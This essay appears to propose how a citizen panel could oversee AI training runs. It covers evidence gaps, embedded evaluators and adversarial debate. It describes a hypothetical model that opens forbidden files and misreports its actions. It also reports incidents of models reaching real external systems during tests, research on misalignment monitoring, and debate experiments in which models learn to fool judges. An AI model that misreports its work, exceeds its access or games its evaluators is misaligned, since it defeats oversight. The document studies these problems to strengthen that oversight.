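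### When the developer makes the tool

The obvious supplier of such a tool is a company that trains large models, which may be the company whose run is under review. If the developer's current model summarises the file on its next one, the company gains from a summary that plays down security concerns, and it controls how the summarising model was trained. Even if the company didn't cheat, a model that had learned from its safety documents might repeat their vocabulary, much as the British assembly's report repeated the experts' slides. The panel would struggle to notice, because it would be reading the summary instead of the other 1,940 pages.

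If the company also ran the tool on its own servers, it might be able to see the panel's questions and drafts. It could then learn which doubts were gaining support and answer only those.

Measuring a model's influence in general offers limited protection. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models, and most discussed policy proposals. Of those who discussed policy, about 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, the average changes tended to resemble those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced material, discuss it and question competing experts. That is mildly reassuring, but unlike the polls, the AI conversations didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

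A model could match the deliberative polls on most of the 65 proposals and still mislead people about the one subject on which its maker stands to gain. Hewitt and colleagues say that differences that benefit the company would be especially concerning. No such poll exists for a particular training run, so the panel would have nothing to compare the model with.

Using a competitor's model wouldn't solve the problem. The competitor might benefit if the run were refused, or might want a lenient precedent for its own next run. Hewitt and colleagues also found that the six models influenced people in very similar ways, so a bias shared by the whole industry could remain even after switching suppliers.

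A safer choice would be a model that anyone can download, run on the panel's own computers in a version fixed before the developer applied. The secretariat could test it for bias by changing the company's name in a file and comparing the summaries, although this would catch only bias that depended on the name. It would be safer still to use AI mainly to search the file, with a page reference for every answer, and not to use it to draft the panel's reasons.

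### Keeping control of the discussion and the text

Spada and Vreeland recommend choosing and assigning moderators at random, so that interest groups can't easily target them and their biases may cancel out. Biases do cancel across many discussions, but each training run gets its own decision. If one facilitator leans towards approval and the next towards refusal, wrongly refusing a safe run doesn't make up for wrongly approving a dangerous one. Changing facilitators during the ten days would work better, though each newcomer would need some time to catch up. It wouldn't remove a bias that facilitators share, as in France, where they consistently avoided conflict and preferred consensus to interim votes.

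Spada and Vreeland also suggest pairing moderators who hold opposing views and warning participants that a moderator may influence them. The warning takes almost no effort to give, so panel members should receive it whatever else the panel does.

Members could also meet without any staff, but a few people might then dominate. This was a risk in France, where facilitation was light. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported a higher carbon tax. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion of the tax, which then dropped off the agenda. Demski and colleagues say it is unclear whether the other members agreed with the protesters. By the last drafting session, 57 percent of those voting backed a five-year moratorium on even discussing an increase, so the protesters may have anticipated the majority's view or helped to create it.

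A simple rule could do part of the facilitator's job. In some of the Yale groups, nobody could speak again until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the first discussion, this raised support for the less popular option by about 17 percentage points, whatever the moderator did. It had no clear effect in the second discussion, where very few students held the minority view. Nine keyholders could enforce the rule themselves with a timer, so an hour a day without staff seems worth trying.

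Each member could write a paragraph of reasons before seeing anyone else's draft. This would preserve doubts that a joint statement might leave out. Members could still copy from the briefing, but a drafter could no longer attribute the briefing's words to them. Members who find writing hard could dictate. The panel would still need lawyers to draft its conditions. The lawyers could set each legal clause beside the members' own version, with a named person responsible for every change. A digital signature can cover the text of the conditions as well as the run, so any later change to the wording would invalidate the signature.

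The last safeguard is a secret individual vote after the discussion. A member who had kept quiet when the facilitator declared agreement could then refuse without explaining herself to eight colleagues. But a secret vote wouldn't undo persuasion. Biased moderators swayed the Yale students even though the students voted secretly. Spada and Vreeland didn't compare secret with open voting, so their experiment can't show how much secrecy helps.

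Individual keys make it harder to keep votes secret, because an ordinary signature shows whose key produced it. Some threshold systems avoid this by combining the members' contributions into one signature that doesn't identify them. The panel would also have to publish its members' reasons without names, and a unanimous result would still reveal how everyone had voted. But when the panel is divided, a member who can't prove how she voted is much harder to bribe.

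## Evidence that only the AI developer holds

Even a panel that runs its own discussions and writes its own reasons can lack a fact that the developer never passed on. Sastry and colleagues think the information given to keyholders would need to be scoped very carefully, because some relevant facts about a run are sensitive. If the developer does the scoping, the company that wants the run approved also decides which facts are relevant to approving it.

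### How a test result reaches the panel

Suppose the developer builds a small trial version of its model before applying, and tests it 400 times. Each time, the model has to finish a task without opening certain files. It opens them in 12 tests, and in three of those it then gives a false account of what it did.

The developer correctly reports that the model followed its instructions in 97 percent of tests. An outside evaluator reads the 12 records and is alarmed by the model's three false accounts of its own behaviour, but the developer redacts them as confidential. The evaluator can publish only that it has concerns, based partly on material it can't describe. The secretariat has 60 pages to cover the whole run, so it writes that an outside evaluator checked the tests and raised some concerns. At the briefing, the nine citizens hear that the model follows instructions 97 percent of the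 time and that outsiders have checked. Nobody has told them anything false, but they don't know that the model sometimes misreports what it did.

| Step | What can drop out | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Tests nobody ran and results nobody read | The developer's staff, if anyone |
| Company report | The three false accounts | Staff, or an evaluator with the raw records |
| Outside evaluation | Redacted details, and anything outside the agreed scope | The evaluator, who may not be free to say what is missing |
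| Secretariat's summary | The evaluator's reasons for concern | The evaluator, or a member who reads the full evaluation |
| Briefing | The concern itself | A member who compares the briefing with the file |

The panel can correct omissions at the last two steps by asking for the full documents, but even the developer may not notice an omission at the first step. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests that were meant to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These transcripts included a fourth incident,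 from January. A much wider search, of 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

An honest report in July would therefore have left out an incident that was discovered later because outsiders were about to look at the records.

Company reports can also contain small errors that only a reader with the underlying data would catch. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether its models could automate research, and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

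A secretariat could copy a developer's public report word for word and still leave its panel unaware of how close a judgment was. Anthropic's public report of August 2026, for example, said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

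### An honest secretariat with one source

An honest secretariat can make sure that its summary matches the developer's report, but not that the report matches the tests. It can ask only about omissions that it already suspects.

Selective reporting can do a lot of damage even when every statement is true. Suppose a dangerous design would pass any given safety test 20 percent of the time, and a sound design 90 percent of the time. If the secretariat picks one test and the design passes, a sound design is 4.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce that result.

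Now suppose the developer runs five separate tests and submits only one that the design passed. A dangerous design would pass at least one of the five about 67 percent of the time, and a sound one almost always would. A sound design is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce a pass that the developer can submit. Even if the secretariat described that test perfectly, the panel would take the evidence to be about three times as strong as it is.

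The developer could register its tests with the secretariat before running them, as drug companies register clinical trials. The secretariat would then know that four results were missing. But registration wouldn't reveal tests that the developer ran quietly beforehand, and somebody who understands the technology would still need to judge whether the registered tests were any good.

### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

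Sastry and colleagues suggest that developers might use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A standard illustration involves two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind man who can't tell them apart. A woman wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can therefore be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which is red.

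A developer could similarly prove, without revealing the model's design, that its plans keep the run below a certain amount of compute. It would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of plans but keeps them secret, and then prove the limit for those plans. If the chips checked the run against the same commitment, the developer couldn't swap in different plans afterwards.

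It could also prove that a committed set of 400 test records contains at most 12 failures. But that proof would reveal nothing about the three false accounts, because nobody asked about them. It also wouldn't show that the records were genuine, that they included every test, or that the developer had tested for the right thing. Before a run starts, nobody can prove how the finished model will behave.

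It also usually takes far more computing power to prove that someone carried out a large computation correctly than to do the computation itself, so proofs about plans and tables of results are more realistic than proofs about a whole training run. Proofs would be most useful when the panel or its evaluator has chosen the question and secrecy is the only obstacle to an answer.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

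Someone who can look around inside the company is more likely to find facts nobody thought to ask about. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's own procedures. This limitation would affect a keyholder panel even more, since the panel votes before there is a finished model to test.

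Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like" access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

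A right to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after that announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic let METR say so and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That aim is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to take most of METR's reasoning on trust.

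In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

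The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a serious problem for keyholders. A company's newest unreleased model is probably the best guide to what its next training run will produce, but a secretariat working from published reports would learn nothing about it from Transluce. The safety committee gets an unredacted copy, and giving a panel confidential findings on similar terms might solve this problem.

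Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's disclosure rules. OpenAI can redact evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined.

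METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Critics said these terms fell short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships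 with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

### How withheld examples changed METR's judgement

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment). The three METR researchers read the company's internal report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

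Their best guess was still that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The withheld examples therefore affected the outside reviewers' reasons, even though the reviewers reached the same verdict as the company. Those reasons help keyholders judge whether the next model would also be safe. Monitoring that is good enough to catch one model misbehaving might work on the next. But if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, that reassurance weakens with every larger training run, which is what the developer would be asking the panel to approve. A secretariat that reported only "outside reviewers agreed that risk was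 low" would leave out the reasons, which matter most to the keyholders' decision.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under weaker terms than METR's later team. Their only evidence was the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. The November assessment of research speed drew on much greater access, but most of its best evidence was redacted before publication. The two reviews covered different subjects, and details of how a company speeds up its research are more valuable to competitors. Still, neither deep access nor a right to publish guarantees that the people relying on an evaluator will see the evidence.

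### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Formal power over a company doesn't guarantee good information about it either. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI agreed to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

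Helen Toner, one of those three, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected her account in *The Economist*. They wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman forthcoming.

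The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports either side.

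This dispute is partly about whether ChatGPT's release was important enough to tell the board about. Managers could honestly have seen it as a minor launch while directors thought they needed to know about it. A panel would have the same argument with developers unless the rules stated in advance what a developer must disclose. The panel should also ask its questions in writing and get written answers, because it is hard to show later that someone failed to mention something in conversation.

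The directors had to threaten the whole company to act on their distrust, but a keyholder panel could refuse a single run and invite the developer to apply again with better evidence.

### A duty of candour

The law could require developers to tell the panel everything material they know, including what counts against them. American patent law has a rule like this because an examiner usually hears only from the applicant. An applicant who deliberately hides something important can lose the right to enforce the entire patent. Operators of American nuclear plants must also give their regulator information that is complete and accurate in all material respects.

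The penalty for hiding a bad result would have to be large. Suppose approval is worth $500 million to a developer, which keeps the money even if someone later discovers that it hid a bad result. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the fine has to exceed $5 billion before hiding the result loses money on average. Cancelling the run, barring the developer from applying for a year, or making the executive who signs the disclosure personally liable might deter hiding without such a large fine.

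Heavy penalties can also lead developers to disclose too much. American patent applicants have responded to their duty of disclosure by sending examiners large numbers of marginal references, a problem that a federal appeals court cited in 2011 when it narrowed the rule. A developer worried about penalties might send the secretariat 20,000 pages instead of 2,000. To prevent this, the law could require the developer to list, in two pages, the findings that count most strongly against its own application. In the earlier example, leaving the three false accounts off that list would be a clear breach if anyone senior knew of them.

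A duty to disclose covers only what the developer knows, so it would not have revealed Anthropic's fourth incident in July. It could also discourage testing, because a company that doesn't test for problems has none to report. The law would need to require certain tests as well as disclosure of the results.

### An evaluator who answers to the panel

The panel could have its own evaluator inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. A developer should have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether redactions were material to its conclusions. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and food inspectors already work on the premises of the companies they oversee.

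An evaluator who started work only when the application arrived would have too little time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Apollo's project will take four months. The panel's evaluator should therefore start work long before the ten days begin. This fits Charnock and colleagues' recommendation that assessments run continuously.

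The evaluator should also choose which records to read. Someone who read 50 of the 400 test records at random would have a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one of the three false accounts, and someone who read 200 would have an 88 percent chance. If the developer picked the records, the chance could be zero. Rare but serious behaviour is easy to miss, so the evaluator needs access to all the records and good tools for searching them.

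Even with complete access, the evaluator would often have to make a judgement call. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and argues that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. A panel that accepted its evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence would depend on the evaluator instead of the developer. This would be an improvement, because the evaluator doesn't profit from the run, but the panel would still need to see the evaluator's reasons.

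### What employees could tell the panel

The developer's employees may be the only people who know about a test that no report mentions. They could be given a confidential way to contact the panel's evaluator, with legal protection against dismissal and against any contract that forbids them to speak. Such contracts have been an obstacle. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could, under its exit agreements, lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. After news reports about the terms, OpenAI released former staff from them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

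An employee may misunderstand a project, hold a grudge or know only part of the story, so the evaluator could treat an employee's report as a reason to check particular records, and brief the panel on what those records contain. Apollo's terms at OpenAI make this harder, because the company must confirm anything based only on conversations with employees before Apollo can publish it. That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. A panel's evaluator should be free to pass on an unconfirmed report, labelled as such, with the company's reply.

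### Refusing when evidence is missing

The panel could also announce that it will assume the worst about anything a developer withholds. In theory, developers would then disclose nearly everything. A developer with excellent test results would disclose them so that nobody assumes they are bad. One with fairly good results would then have to disclose too, or be grouped with developers whose results are worse, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the panel knows the results exist and can check them, so it would not help with a test the panel had never heard of.

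A strict version of this rule would also punish developers with good reasons for secrecy. But a developer can keep something from the public and still show it to the panel. If each of nine members had a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9 percent. That risk may be acceptable for a trade secret but far too high for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

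For the most dangerous material, the panel could refuse to sign unless its own evaluator had seen everything and reported that the part withheld from the panel wouldn't change the assessment. The developer could then keep its secrets from the nine citizens, but not from everyone outside the company. The panel would rely heavily on the evaluator's opinion, so it would be wise to have a second evaluator read the same material and look for reasons to disagree.

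## Briefings by opposing sides

In an adversarial briefing, one team argues for a training run and another argues against it before the same panel, much as opposing sides do in court. Having a second evaluator look for reasons to disagree with the first would be a small step towards this.

Hearing from opposing sides can help people who can't check the facts. Suppose the developer's team says that nobody managed to steal the model in a security test, and the opposing team replies that the test lasted only two days. The nine citizens couldn't have discovered that on their own, and they can't verify it. But if the developer's team doesn't dispute it, the citizens have good reason to believe it, because that team had the strongest motive to deny it.

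### When both sides know the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) works out when this reasoning holds. In its model, interested parties give a decision maker evidence that she can verify, so they can withhold information but can't make it up. A shrewd decision maker who knows the subject and what the parties want may need only one party, since she can assume the worst about anything missing. If she is less shrewd or less well informed, competition between parties isn't generally enough to make up for it, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

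Suppose the panel can authorise any share of the compute the developer asked for, and someone who knew all the facts would authorise 40 percent. The developer wants as much as possible and the opposing team wants as little as possible. If the panel has heard part of the evidence and is about to authorise 70 percent, the opposing team can bring the figure down to 40 by disclosing the rest. If the panel is leaning towards 20 percent, the developer can raise it to 40 in the same way, so the members don't have to guess what either side is hiding.

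Opposing briefings work only if each team knows the facts that help its side and the panel draws the right conclusion from them. An opposing team can't disclose the three false accounts in the developer's test records if it has never seen those records. The teams must also really want different outcomes. If the opposing team's staff hoped to work for the developer one day, both teams might keep quiet about the same weakness.

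Competition helps much less when the parties can lie. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) gave people a minute to answer each of a series of two-choice maths questions. Before each question, two participants acting as advisers saw the correct answer and told the others which answer to pick. One adviser earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every listener who answered incorrectly. The listeners knew about these payments but not which adviser received which.

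Listeners who were weak at maths still did worse than strong listeners, who could work out for themselves which adviser was lying. This gap closed when the advisers faced a penalty for lying, when the experimenters might check their statements, or when the advisers exchanged reasons. Even a $1 penalty could be enough, although a successful liar could make $5.50. These measures less reliably closed the gap between hard and easy questions, and most questions about a training run would be hard for a lay panel.

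### Paying someone to look

In the model of interested parties, the parties already have the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to find it. They showed that hiring two partisan investigators can cost less than hiring one to cover both sides, if the person hiring them can't see how hard anyone searched and can base pay only on the decision.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the panel gives full approval if it hears strong evidence only in favour, and refuses if it hears strong evidence only against. If it hears both or neither, it authorises a small trial run. Searching for evidence on one side costs $100,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time.

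A single investigator gets a bonus if the panel reaches a clear decision, either full approval or refusal. If she searches for evidence on one side, she has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. If she searches both sides, her chance rises only to 48 percent (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The second search costs her $100,000, so the extra 8 percentage points justify it only if the bonus is at least $1.25 million. The panel would then pay her at least $600,000 on average for two searches that cost her $200,000. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade her to do both.

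Suppose two advocates each get a bonus only if their own side wins. If both search, each wins 24 percent of the time, so a bonus of about $417,000 is enough to make each of them search. On average, the two advocates' bonuses cost $200,000 in total.

This arrangement gives advocates a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side. If the developer's advocate finds a flaw and hides it, and the opponent's advocate doesn't find it, the panel never hears about it. The case for two advocates is also weaker if the panel can pay directly for evidence, because one investigator could then earn money for findings that cancel each other out. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to such contracts and still finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

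A developer already has a reason to argue for its own training run, so a keyholder system would only have to pay the team arguing against it. Paying that team each time the keyholders refused a run would tempt it to exaggerate. It would be safer to pay the team a fixed fee, plus a bonus for each important fact it found that the developer hadn't disclosed.

### What an opponent adds to the nine-member panel

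When the nine citizens shared a briefing that misled all of them 10 percent of the time, they had about a 12 percent chance of approving a bad run, compared with 2 percent when their errors were independent. Suppose an opposing team exposes a misleading briefing 70 percent of the time, and the citizens' errors are then independent again. Then 3 percent of briefings still mislead the panel, and the chance of approving a bad run falls to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 5 percent.

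The gain is smaller if both teams rely on the same developer file. An opposing team that reads all 2,000 pages of the file can catch omissions from the secretariat's 60-page briefing, but not omissions from the file itself. If gaps in the file cause half of all misleading briefings, the team exposes only 35 percent of the total, and the chance of a wrong approval is about 8 percent.

| Misleading briefings caused by gaps in the developer's file | Misleading briefings exposed | Chance of approving a bad run |
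|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 5% |
| Half | 35% | 8% |
| Four in five | 14% | 10% |
| All | 0% | 12% |

The 70 percent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for anything like a training run. The table also leaves out any sound runs that the opposing team might persuade the panel to reject.

### Citizens who hear both campaigns in Oregon

The US state of Oregon has tried opposing briefings with randomly selected citizens. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 25 voters spend four or five days studying an upcoming statewide ballot measure. They question campaigners for and against it, along with independent specialists, and then write a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* traces the scheme to a 2009 law that let the state try it. A second law made it permanent in 2011.

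In 2010 one panel reviewed Measure 73, which would lengthen minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and repeated drunk driving. A poll that September put public support at around 70 percent, but the panel opposed the measure by 21 to 3. In its statement, which the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021) republished, the panel warned that the measure would cost $238 million over ten years and that its definition of explicit material covered sexting. Supporters had little reason to raise either point.

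A panel that hears both sides can also split almost evenly. In 2016 another panel backed a $3 billion tax increase by 11 to 9, according to Willamette Week's *Independent Citizen Panel Endorses Proposed $3 Billion Tax Increase* (2016).

These votes show that citizens can hear rival campaigns and still reach a decision, even an unpopular one. It's unclear how much hearing both sides contributed, because no similar panel heard only one campaign, and the citizens also had several days of study and independent specialists to question. Oregon's panels also had an easier job than keyholders would. Anyone can read a ballot measure, and both campaigns usually exist before the review starts. With a training run, the developer holds most of the facts, and there may be no campaign against the run.

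### Opposing experts and jurors

Courts have more experience with opposing experts. In 1993 the US Supreme Court said that cross-examination and contrary evidence would help protect jurors from bad science. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing whether they do, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

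In experiments with Lora Levett, Kovera varied the quality of the research behind one expert's testimony and whether a second expert opposed it. Opposing testimony made mock jurors doubt both experts, whether the research was sound or flawed. Had it worked as the court hoped, it would have hurt flawed research more. In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera attributes the jurors' doubt to two mental shortcuts: they took the experts for hired guns, and they took the disagreement as a sign that scientists in the field had reached no consensus.

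General distrust would make a panel refuse more often without making it better informed. Suppose each member independently has an 80 percent chance of signing a sound run. The panel would then approve 98 percent of sound runs. If hearing experts disagree lowered each member's chance to 60 percent, the panel would approve only 73 percent. It could get almost the same result without a hearing by requiring seven signatures instead of five.

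But how the opposing side makes its case seems to matter. Jurors judged the evidence better when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws in a study. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped them notice that a study had no control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) tested several other improvements and concluded that these needed more research.

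The lawyers weren't much better than the jurors at telling sound research from flawed research. When Kovera and colleagues showed them an expert's planned testimony, 95 percent said they would try to keep it out of the trial, regardless of the quality of the research. They also criticised the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. An opposing team of lawyers might attack every part of a developer's file equally hard, which would teach the panel very little. The team would need people who understand AI training and can show the citizens a flaw step by step.

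Keyholders would have some advantages over Levett and Kovera's jurors, who read a trial transcript and so couldn't question the experts. Nine citizens with ten days could ask each expert to respond to the other.

Some Australian and Canadian courts go further and have the experts testify together. The experts first write a joint report on what they agree and disagree about, then testify only on the disagreements and question each other. The Civil Jury Project (2016), a research programme at New York University, notes that Australia doesn't use this method in jury trials, so its popularity there is little evidence of how it would work with lay panels.

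Writing a joint report doesn't seem to make opposing experts less partisan either. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and doctoral students judge whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Those working for the prosecution rated the defendant as much more responsible than those working for the defence, even when the two sides had to write a joint report. The researchers had put people on the side they already favoured, so the gap isn't surprising, but working together didn't narrow it. A joint report could still save a panel several days by showing which points neither side disputes.

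### Debates between AI systems

AI researchers study opposing arguments because people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable or less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with using a single AI adviser that argues for one assigned answer, which may be wrong.

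In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text the debaters had read. Other experiments, in which the debaters had no such advantage, gave mixed results.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while a single adviser left it at about 60 percent. The single adviser was most harmful when it argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one; only 49 percent of them kept their answer. Debate had a clear advantage over the single adviser for people with mainstream views, but its advantage for sceptics was small enough to be due to chance.

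*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern on less familiar subjects. In it, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Those who read a debate went from 41 to 58 percent correct, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51 to 49 percent. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 58 percent isn't much better than chance, since there were only two possible answers.

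Accuracy was higher when the researchers pooled the answers that people had given separately after reading a debate. A majority vote was right 62.5 percent of the time, and 65 percent when votes were weighted by confidence. Some of the same people then talked in groups for up to ten minutes, which barely changed their accuracy. A panel has other reasons to discuss a run, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest recording each member's view before the discussion starts.

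Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Both sides had the same evidence, but the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average advocate might have less effect. But the shift could easily decide a close case. If it raised each member's chance of signing from 50 to 58.6 percent, the panel's chance of approving the run would rise from 50 to about 70 percent.

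Experiments with AI judges are less like the nine citizens' situation, but they help explain when opposition works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved coding or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution and hardly more likely to reject a right one.

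In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judge also checked less once there was a critic, and summarised the critic's objections as if they were testimony. Deference on a panel would look much like this. A single critique provided most of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a panel may gain less from a long hearing than from a good opponent and members who test the claims they hear.

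Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing longer and longer objections, so the researchers had to limit their length. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. People paid to oppose training runs might discover the same tactics, so the panel should limit the length of both sides' submissions.

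### How a hearing might run

A hearing for the nine citizens could combine the parts of these procedures that seem to work:

1. **Equal access and budgets.** The opposing team starts work weeks before the ten days begin. It can read the same internal records as the people preparing the developer's case, and both teams have the same budget for the hearing.
2. **Exchange of evidence.** Two weeks before the hearing, each team sends the other everything it plans to use. The developer includes its list of the findings that count most against the run. A team can add something later only if the panel agrees.
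3. **Agreed facts.** Technical staff from both teams meet without lawyers and write down what they agree on and where they differ. Beside each agreed fact, they note whether the opposing team checked it or took it from the developer's file.
4. **Opening cases.** Each team gets ten pages and an hour, and a coin toss decides who goes first.
5. **Cross-examination.** Each team questions the other's witnesses on the disputed points, using diagrams or demonstrations where possible.
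6. **Panel questions.** Members write questions privately and both teams answer every one. If the members still can't tell which team is right, they can ask an adviser who takes no side.
7. **Written disagreements.** For each point still in dispute, both teams write half a page that includes the strongest evidence against their own view. Members record how they would vote before they start discussing the run.

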